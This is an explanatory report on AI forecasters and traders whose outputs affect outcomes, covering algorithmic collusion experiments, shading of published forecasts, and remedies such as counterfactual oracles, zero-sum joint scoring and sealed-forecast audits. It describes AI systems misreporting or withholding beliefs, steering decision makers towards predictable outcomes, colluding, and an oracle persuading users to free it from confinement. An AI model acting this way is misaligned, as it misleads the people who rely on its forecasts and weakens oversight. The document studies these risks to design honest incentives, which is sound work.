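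To behave this way, a trader needs only a table in which large orders have the highest value after an unusually large price move and small orders do otherwise. It does not have to work out that its rival has switched to large orders. Dou and colleagues explain how such a table develops. While both traders order at random, large orders do best, so both settle into trading heavily, which earns little. The value of a large order after a modest price move then falls, because it leads back into this unprofitable pattern. Eventually it drops below the value of a small order, which the traders have hardly tried since the early stages. Both then switch to small orders and do well enough to keep using them.

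With a lot of noise, a trader can't infer enough about the other trader's order from the price for punishment to work. The AI traders still held back and again made about 54 each, but this time because of a flaw in how they learn. A large order loses heavily if noise traders happen to buy at the same time. The trader then lowers its estimate of what that order earns and stops using it, so it never discovers that the loss was bad luck. If a large order does well by luck instead, the trader keeps using it until the results average out and correct the overestimate.

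When the researchers forced one trader to order more in the noisy market, it made extra money and its rival didn't respond. Each trader would have done better by ordering more, so this restraint isn't a reaction to any incentive and doesn't count as shading in the sense used here. Anyone who saw only the orders and prices could easily mistake it for shading. The traders' patience is a better clue, because making them care less about future profit weakened the restraint that came from punishment but had little effect on the restraint that came from learning bias.

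Better learning reduces the bias. A trader that changes its table entries by much less than 1% at a time averages over more lucky and unlucky outcomes, though it takes longer to learn. A trader gains by making this improvement while its rival learns crudely, but if both make it, both end up with less. Dou and colleagues found that traders allowed to choose their own learning rate could settle on a crude one.

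### How far the result reaches

The experiment can't show whether AI traders discover the basic restraint in Kyle's model, because the researchers built that restraint into the orders the traders could choose from. The smallest order was slightly below the cartel's and the largest slightly above the competitive one. Even if both traders had always chosen the largest, the price would have moved only about 68% of the way to the true value, so the traders learned only how much further to hold back.

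The punishment result also depends on an unusual market maker. In the low-noise market, noise orders are typically less than a thousandth the size of informed ones, so anyone who knew how the AI traders behaved could work out the asset's value almost exactly from the total order. The price stays wrong because the market maker hardly tries to correct it. Dou and colleagues prove that punishment can't sustain restraint when the market maker cares mainly about accuracy, as in Kyle's model. In their simulations of such a market, only the learning bias remained.

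Yang, in a discussion also titled *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether anyone would train a trading algorithm for so long, and whether conditions would stay the same while it learned. The runs took about 20 million to 50 billion periods to settle, which is about three and a half to 8,500 years at one trade per second during American market hours. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulator instead, but the simulated market would have to react to orders as the real one does.

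American regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, but Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms in real trading systems may not rely on Q-learning. They present their work as a proof of concept.

### A dispute over the word collusion

Dou and colleagues call both kinds of restraint collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, whereas Dou and colleagues say in their abstract that there is no agreement or intent. They define the word by behaviour instead. Their traders collude if they earn more than they would in competition and each could make a short-term gain at the others' expense by dropping the restraint.

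Brown is right about ordinary usage, and the point matters legally because competition law is aimed at agreements between people. But whether the behavior is called collusion makes no difference to someone who relies on the price. By the formulas above, the price reflects 58% of what the traders know about the asset's value instead of 67%. Kyle's lone insider keeps half of its information out of the price without colluding with anyone.

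Using one word for both kinds of restraint obscures how differently they would respond to a remedy. Hiding past prices from the traders ended the punishment, but it would do little about the learning bias, which doesn't depend on watching a rival.

### Language models in Kyle's market

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel*, argue that collusion requires enforcement, meaning that a trader who deviates ends up worse off. They test for enforcement by copying a running market, forcing one trader in the copy to deviate, and comparing how its rival behaves in the two versions.

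They first tried Q-learners in Kyle's market, without the additional investors. At ordinary noise levels, the traders held back almost as much as a cartel, but a trader that deviated profited, and its rival never reacted. Traders that counted only current-period profit, and so couldn't be deterred by future punishment, held back even more. The restraint disappeared when the traders could also learn what the orders they hadn't placed would have earned. These results support the learning-bias explanation. They don't count against the punishment found by Dou and colleagues, whose theory rules out punishment in a market like this one.

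Tran and Yu also had language models trade. The prompt described the market in plain words and asked the model to maximise its total profit, without mentioning competition or collusion. GPT-5.5, which reasoned before answering, placed orders that on average almost exactly matched those of two competing insiders, whether noise trading was light or heavy. Its profits were about a tenth lower than theirs. This is good evidence that a general-purpose model can hold back to limit its price impact without any training in that market. The evidence is about trades, though, and does not show whether the model would misreport its beliefs to someone who asked.

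Models that answered without reasoning barely changed their orders when the amount of noise changed. This behavior can look like almost any strategy, depending on the noise level. Suppose two traders each always buy one share for every dollar by which the asset is underpriced. If noise orders have a standard deviation of one share per dollar of uncertainty about the asset's value, competing insiders would each buy 0.71 shares per dollar of underpricing and cartel members 0.53, so the two traders look reckless. If the noise doubles, those figures double to 1.41 and 1.06, and the same traders look more restrained than a cartel.

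Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, against copies of itself in the market with twice the noise. It learned exactly this rule, ordering a quantity equal to the number the prompt gave as the asset's value. Its profits were 15% above the competitive level, as high as a cartel's, but it traded in the same way when it had no rival, and its rival did not respond to any deviation. A slightly larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, ended up close to the competitive outcome.

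### Evidence from product pricing

The other experiments with language models concern firms that set prices. They are only indirectly relevant to forecasting, but they help show which strategies models learn in training.

Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B against a rival that kept undercutting its prices unless a costly price war stopped it. Starting the war would have been profitable overall, but the model learned only to match the rival's cuts. It tried a price war just 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers. When the researchers replaced one answer in ten with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen that answer itself, it learned the strategy in every run, though mostly only in the situations where they had forced it.

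This suggests that more elaborate forms of shading may be hard to learn by trial and error. In the two-round market with published trades, for example, an insider sometimes sells shares that it knows are underpriced. Each such sale loses money at first, so a model that seldom tries one may never learn that it can pay off later. Buying a bit less than usual, or reporting 61% instead of 60%, requires only a small change in behavior.

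*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1 to study how differences between sellers affect their prices.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that cares only about the short term | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
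| Two patient agents of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

High prices therefore depended heavily on the sellers being alike in everything but size. If trading works the same way, AI traders from rival companies would find it harder than copies of one model to hold back together. But Keppo and colleagues measured prices, not enforcement, and Tran and Yu found that language models often set high prices out of habit. Learning bias doesn't require coordination either. In Dou and colleagues' noisy market, it still produced substantial extra profits on average when the two traders learned at different rates.

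### Forecasters told that people will act on their answers

No published experiment seems to test whether a language model changes its forecast when told that the forecast will be published or traded on. Forecasting benchmarks don't test this either. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models given news and market prices were more cautious than the market, and rarely followed it when prices implied that an outcome was almost certain. Because the comparison didn't vary what would happen to the forecasts, it can't show whether the models were shading or were just cautious about information they couldn't check.

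A direct test would be fairly simple to build. Researchers could simulate the start-up's investors, which would let them know exactly how the true chance responds to a published number. They could then ask a model for two forecasts, one sealed until the outcome and one that investors will read. A model that doesn't account for its own influence would give the same number both times. An honest model that does account for it would publish 60%, and one that optimizes its Brier score would publish 80%.

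The researchers could explain the investors' behaviour in the prompt to test whether a model exploits influence it knows about. Or they could leave the investors out of the prompt and train the model on its scores over many rounds. If its published forecasts then rose towards 80%, the model would have learned to shade from the training.

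## Ways to remove the incentive

Exponential scoring rules, conditional forecasts, randomised decisions and payment by results all reduce a forecaster's incentive to shade its reports, but have the drawbacks described earlier. The remaining remedies hide some forecasts from readers, change what the forecaster is rewarded for, or bring in rivals who profit from its errors. Most of them address incentives created by rewarding accuracy, and few do much about a forecaster that can profit from trading or has a stake in what listeners do.

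### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

A forecaster can't gain by influencing its readers if it earns a score only when it has none. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle" that works in three steps:

1. The oracle writes its answer, which nobody has read yet.
2. Usually, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero and then shows the answer to the users.
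3. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone for good. It waits for the outcome and pays the oracle a proper score. This is called an erasure.

In the bank example, the chance of a run was 30% if the paper printed nothing. The AI's score now depends only on the days when the paper prints nothing, so it does best by forecasting 30%. Once readers see that number, the true chance falls to 24.6%. The forecast is then about 5 points too high, but the AI no longer gains by announcing that a run is certain.

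Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that a very capable oracle could write an answer that persuades its users to release it from confinement, which is a worse danger than a skewed forecast. An answer that nobody reads can't persuade anyone, and users read the others only after the oracle has shut down without a reward.

If the system erases a fraction e of the answers, the AI's expected Brier penalty is

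e × (0.21 + (p − 0.3)²)

The best report is 30% for any e above zero, so erasures can be rare, but rare erasures make learning slow. At e = 1%, the AI must answer 100,000 questions to receive 1,000 scores. Rare erasures also weaken the incentive to report accurately. A misreport of 10 percentage points lowers the expected score by 0.0001 instead of 0.01, and a slight outside stake could outweigh that. Developers could restore the incentive by multiplying each score by 100, but the scores would then vary much more.

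Users also lose the erased answers, and they can't ask another copy of the oracle the same question. If the editors kept asking new copies until an answer wasn't erased, readers would always see a forecast, so each copy would have to predict the effect of a later copy's answer. If all the copies give the same number, that number is right only at a fixed point, and a 90% forecast that causes a run becomes possible again. A rival newspaper with its own oracle creates a similar problem, unless the two papers erase their answers together.

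*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which erasures happen only inside the AI's planning model. The AI works out which answer would score best if nobody read it, but users always receive the answer. However, the answers are only as good as the AI's model of a world where nobody reads them.

### Questions about a world without readers

Both versions predict what would happen if nobody read the prediction, which may not be what the user wanted to know. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. With no forecast, the companies would earn 0, 1, 2, up to 25. If a forecast was published, the company instead earned 70% of its original amount plus 60% of the forecast, so the forecast partly fulfilled itself.

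The network learned only from erased answers, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For a company that would earn 6 if no forecast were published, the trained network forecasts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. To be accurate after its own effect, the public forecast would have had to be 10.5.

A warning should often predict what will happen if nobody reads it, since a power company wants to know whether a transformer will fail if it does nothing. Scoring only unread warnings also protects a good forecaster's record, because a warning that prevents a failure no longer counts as an error. However, some warnings must then be withheld from the people they are meant for. With 100 transformers and a 1% erasure rate, about one owner never sees the warning and runs a 70% risk of failure.

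The design is less useful to a hospital that wants to know how many patients will arrive after the public has read the forecast. It also works less well for advice, because an oracle asked whether a treatment will work has a reason to answer well only if doctors still test the treatment after its answer is erased.

All of this assumes that the oracle's only goal is a high score on the current question and that it can't tamper with the scoring. If the oracle's owner trades on published answers, or if training also rewards the oracle for pleasing users, it again has an incentive to distort the answers that people read.

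### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can say, which leaves it little room to persuade them. It has to choose from a list of short answers that its users believe to be safe, such as "yes" and "no", or the names of companies on a stock exchange.

Asking several questions can easily undermine the limit on possible answers. Suppose users think 32 possible answers are safe but have a question with 1,024. They could ask two oracles for half of the answer each, but the halves might combine into a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise checking and rewarding each part before asking for the next.

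Limiting the AI to a short list of forecasts does much less to prevent shading. Suppose the newspaper's AI can print only "run" or "no run", readers treat these as forecasts of 100% and 0%, and the AI earns a point for being right. "Run" would be right 94.6% of the time and "no run" 91.9% of the time, so the AI prints "run". This raises the risk of a run on the bank from 30% with no forecast to 94.6%.

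Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this and recommend the design for questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. They write that the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. Users therefore need some idea of how people will respond before they can tell whether a question is safe to ask.

### A fixed fee and an audit

An auditor can punish a misreport directly, whatever the reason for it. In Chan's model, the expected fine grows with the distance between the report and the honest forecast. As long as the start-up's forecaster also received a Brier score, these fines moved its report closer to the honest 60% but never all the way there.

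Chan proposes replacing the accuracy score with a fixed fee. The forecaster can then affect only the fine, so it reports exactly 60%, however small the fine is.

An outside stake brings back some of the distortion. Suppose the forecaster's owner gains 0.02 points for every 10 percentage points added to the forecast p, and the average penalty is (p − 0.6)² points. The best report is then 70%, which gains 0.02 points over a report of 60% and loses 0.01 to the penalty. A larger penalty would again shrink the error but not remove it.

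The harder problem is still finding out what the honest forecast was. If a financial institution misreports an economic figure, a court can demand its documents. Chan concedes that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one, and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. Developers could subtract a penalty from an AI's training reward, but they would need to know the honest forecast for every training question, and if they knew that, they could train the AI to report it instead.

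### Paying only for the gap between report and outcome

Boeken and colleagues propose dropping the uncertainty part of the penalty and penalizing the forecaster only for the gap between its report and the true chance, which they call the divergence. Making the world more predictable then no longer improves the forecaster's score.

The sponsor can use repeated outcomes to estimate the gap between the forecast and the true chance of success, which it can't observe. Suppose the AI publishes the same forecast, p, for two similar start-ups whose outcomes are independent. Its error on each is 1 − p if the start-up succeeds and −p if it fails. The penalty is the product of the two errors. For a forecast of 60%, this is 0.16 if both succeed, 0.36 if both fail and −0.24, a reward, if only one succeeds. If the true chance is 60%, the average penalty is zero. If the AI instead forecasts 80%, which makes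 the true chance 68%, the average penalty is 0.0144, the square of the 12-point gap.

With n start-ups, of which a share s succeed, the formula is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

Even an honest forecaster's numbers will differ from s by chance, and the second term removes the average effect of these differences. Without it, the penalty would include 1/n of the event's uncertainty, so the forecaster would still have some reason to reduce that uncertainty.

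Any single payment is noisy. With ten start-ups, an honest forecaster's penalty has a standard deviation of about 0.036, well above the average amount a forecaster loses by reporting 80%. With 100 start-ups, it is about 0.003. Boeken and colleagues point out that the noise doesn't change which report is best on average, but it would matter to anyone using the payments to train an AI or choose between two.

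A bigger limitation is that many important events, such as a particular election or bank run, happen only once. For conditional forecasts, Boeken and colleagues' formula needs at least two independent outcomes for every action. If start-ups all do well in a boom and badly in a slump, their outcomes aren't independent. The product of two errors then averages out to the squared gap plus the uncertainty the start-ups share, and the forecaster again gains by reducing that uncertainty.

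Divergence payment would have an unusual advantage in the bank example if there were many similar banks. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all incur no penalty on average, so the AI would have no reason to prefer a panic. But it would also have no reason to avoid one, and the smallest outside stake would be enough to determine which forecast it gave.

### Making forecasters compete

If outcomes don't repeat, a sponsor can compare the forecaster with a rival. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of the others. The payments add to zero, so a forecaster can gain only what the others lose.

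Suppose two AIs advise the intensive care unit described earlier, where patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the AIs forecast a and b for the treatment that the hospital chooses, and the true chance of death is q, the first AI's expected payment under the Brier score is

(b − q)² − (a − q)²

The uncertainty, q(1 − q), cancels out because both AIs predict the same event. Withholding care still makes the outcome easier to predict, but that now helps both AIs equally, so neither gains by steering the hospital.

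For each treatment, the hospital uses the more favourable of the two forecasts. If one AI falsely puts the risk with extra care at 95%, the other can honestly say 20%. The hospital then provides the care, and the liar expects to lose 0.56 points to the honest AI. If one AI falsely claims that patients do well without care, the hospital withholds it, and the liar expects to lose even more. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and every forecaster is honest about it. It also proves that no other kind of symmetric rule can achieve this, so honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident.

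The decision maker never has to take a bad action on purpose, so this avoids the main drawback of randomised decisions. If it wants honest forecasts for other actions too, it can randomise among those it finds acceptable. It can also handle a long list by repeatedly comparing one half with the other and discarding the worse half, which finds the best of 1,000 actions in ten rounds.

### Unequal information and collusion

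The main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows more than its rival, it can gain by steering the decision towards the action the rival understands least. Suppose both AIs know that action 0 succeeds half the time, but only one knows that action 1 succeeds 40% of the time. The other thinks the figure is 10%. If the better informed AI is honest, the decision maker takes action 0 and neither AI gains. If it instead reports 51% for action 1, the decision maker takes action 1, which is the worse option. The better informed AI's forecast is then off by 11 percentage points and its rival's by 30, so it expects to gain about 0.08 in score.

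*Joint Scoring Rules* treats this as an open problem. It suggests the danger is smaller when one model makes both forecasts and so has the same information each time.

However, using one model for both forecasts makes collusion easier. The proof assumes that each forecaster takes the other's report as given. If both AIs falsely put the risk with extra care at 95%, the hospital withholds that care, and zero-sum scoring penalizes neither AI. Either AI would score higher by reporting honestly while the other lied, but two copies that reason alike may not choose independently. They gain nothing from the lie unless they share an outside stake, such as an owner who pays for the care.

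Cooperation between forecasters can also help the decision maker. If the decision maker averages the forecasts instead of using the most favourable one, the proof covers only two forecasters, because a single honest forecaster among three or more may not be able to outweigh the others. If honest forecasters can act together, the result holds for any number of forecasters.

### Tests of zero-sum training

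*Joint Scoring Rules* tests the idea in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network sets the true probabilities. A simulated user reads the forecasts and tends to choose the action with the best expected result. The training deliberately encourages steering by adjusting the forecaster partly according to how its forecasts change the user's choice.

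With ordinary scoring, the forecaster learned to steer the user towards predictable actions. It became more accurate about the chosen action than any other version. Its accuracy over all eight actions rose at first but then dropped sharply, and the user's results stopped improving at the same point. When its forecast for one action was very wrong, the forecaster had an incentive to steer the user away from that action and so leave the forecast wrong.

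Under zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy kept rising and the user did better. This happened whether the forecaster competed against a frozen copy of itself or against a slightly different forecast that the same network produced with some of its units randomly switched off.

In another test, the forecaster had already learned to steer outcomes. Competition between the two slightly different forecasts removed this behavior faster and more fully than training that only stopped rewarding influence. Competition with an identical copy worked about as well as that training.

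The results changed little with three or more forecasters, or when the Brier score replaced the logarithmic score. But the two forecasts always came from the same network, so they were based on nearly the same information. The experiments don't test the case where one forecaster knows much more than the other, which is where the theory is weakest.

### Many small traders

Reducing each forecaster's influence also weakens the incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues model a simple prediction market in which the public sees a weighted average of the traders' forecasts, and each trader receives a proper score for its own forecast. If a trader with 1% of the weight changes its forecast by one point, the average moves by only a hundredth of a point, so the trader can do little to affect the outcome even though it still has a stake in it.

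For the start-up, each point added to the public forecast raises the true chance by 0.4 points. Equal traders scored with the Brier score would then settle on these numbers.

| Number of traders | Market forecast | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 68.0% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 60.7% | 60.3% |
| 100 | 60.1% | 60.0% |

One large trader can spoil this. If it has half the weight and 50 small traders share the rest, the large trader forecasts 63.7% and the small ones 61.0%. The market's forecast is 62.3%, while the true chance is 60.9%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that each small trader is more accurate than the market. But if the public read the small traders' forecasts instead, those traders would gain influence and the model would no longer apply.

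Customers of one AI company don't count as small traders if the AI is rewarded for their combined results, because a hundred accounts that follow the same forecast have the influence of a single large trader. The model also assumes that everyone knows how the public will respond, and that everyone reports once, at the same time, so nobody can gain by waiting or bluffing.

Even a market of tiny traders may settle on a harmful forecast. In the bank example, the forecast could end up near 90% as easily as near 10%. Near 90%, each trader would be right to predict the panic, even though none would have chosen it.

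### Relying on other traders to correct the price

Other traders can also profit by undoing a distortion. If an AI's owner pushes a contract from 50% to 60% to influence a decision, anyone who knows that 60% is too high can make money by selling.

In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009), the economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea added a manipulator to a version of Kyle's market. The manipulator wants the price to be near some target. If traders know the average target, they allow for it, and the manipulation doesn't move the price on average. The unpredictable part of the target acts like extra noise orders, which make information more valuable.

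In Kyle's single-round example, noise orders had a standard deviation of 1,000 shares and the insider expected to make $5,000. If a manipulator adds independent orders with the same standard deviation, the combined standard deviation is 1,414 shares and the insider's expected profit rises to about $7,070. If it costs $6,000 to find out what the share is worth, someone will pay that only when the manipulator is trading. The price will then reflect half of what they learn, instead of none of it.

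Correcting a manipulated price requires a trader who can get the relevant information and has enough money to trade on it. If the manipulator is an AI that knows more than everyone else, there may be nobody who can correct the price. Traders must also expect manipulation, or they may mistake manipulative trades for trades based on new information.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how well traders correct manipulated prices. They used Manifold, a site where users trade in a play currency that they could convert into donations to charity. For each of 817 markets selected for the study, they chose at random whether to push the price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5 points or leave it alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

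| Time after the trades | Gap between markets pushed up and markets pushed down |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Traders corrected a quarter of the distortion in the first week and very little in the next three weeks. Someone who based a decision on the price a month later would still have been misled by about 3.5 of the original 5 points.

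Traders corrected prices faster in busier markets. After a week, they had undone 33% of the distortion in markets with an above-median number of traders, and 17% in the others. For questions that also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could check another forecast, they had undone 47%, compared with 23% for the rest. That difference could be due to chance, but it fits Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation that traders partly learn from the price, so some of them believe a distorted price.

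The experiment is weak evidence about large markets. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than $2 to move by 5 points. At a price near 50%, a trader who corrected the error could therefore expect to make about 10 cents. Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on a reward large enough to pay for research, and 10 cents is far too little.

Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72, and traders again corrected only part of the distortion over the following week. They suspect, though nobody has tested it, that a price change of the same size might last even longer in a very large market, because it would cost more to undo and look more like the result of an informed trade.

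In an older experiment with the opposite result, which they cite, Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them before the race. The effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Those bettors would learn the result the same day and may have largely agreed about the horses. In markets on wars or new technology, traders may wait months for the outcome and have little other information. AI traders that have learned to hold back, like those in the simulations described earlier, would correct prices even more slowly.

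### Detecting shading

A sponsor can look for shading by comparing the forecaster's stated probabilities with how often the events happened. The start-up's forecaster says 80% when the true chance is 68%, and over about 60 such forecasts that gap would be twice its standard error. Smaller gaps take many more forecasts to detect. When the forecast was self-defeating, the forecaster reported 57.8% while believing 60.9%, and an auditor would need about 1,000 forecasts for that gap to reach twice its standard error.

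Checking calibration can't reveal that a forecaster is making its own forecasts come true. If the newspaper's AI predicts a 90% chance of a run at each of many banks, and 90% of them suffer one, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated even if they caused the runs.

A forecaster that withholds detail can also have a perfect calibration record. Suppose half of a group of start-ups have a 90% chance of success and half have a 30% chance, and only the AI knows which are which. If it gives every start-up a 60% chance, its forecasts match the 60% that succeed. Reporting the true chances would have lowered its average Brier penalty from 0.24 to 0.15, but nobody would know that without a better forecaster to compare it with. A record of final forecasts also doesn't show whether the AI delayed sharing what it knew.

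Unpublished forecasts can help with these cases. Suppose the newspaper withholds a random half of its AI's forecasts. If runs follow 90% of the published warnings but only 30% of the withheld ones, publishing the warnings is causing runs, and a few dozen banks would be enough to show it. Detecting an influence of 5 percentage points on events that are about 60% likely would take roughly 770 cases in each group.

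An honest forecast can also have influence, so influence doesn't prove shading. But if the AI knows which forecasts the paper will publish, an auditor can compare the calibration of its published and sealed forecasts. Suppose the start-up forecaster's sealed forecasts match the results and its published ones are 12 points too high. The accuracy of the sealed forecasts makes a simple lack of skill unlikely. But the forecaster may have overlooked or misjudged its readers' reaction, and the auditor would have to rule that out before calling the error shading.

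Sealed forecasts can also expose an AI that hides information to protect trading profits. A forecast sealed until trading ends can't move the price, so it gives away nothing the owner could still use. Suppose an AI publicly puts the chance of a ruined orange crop at 65%, but puts it at 90% in a sealed forecast the same morning. When the sponsor opens the sealed forecast, it will see what the AI held back and when.

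An owner who expects this comparison could have the AI report 65% both times. The sponsor can discourage that by paying for the sealed forecast according to its Brier score, which the lie would worsen by 0.0625 points on average. Whether that is enough depends on how much the sponsor pays per point compared with the profit from the trade.
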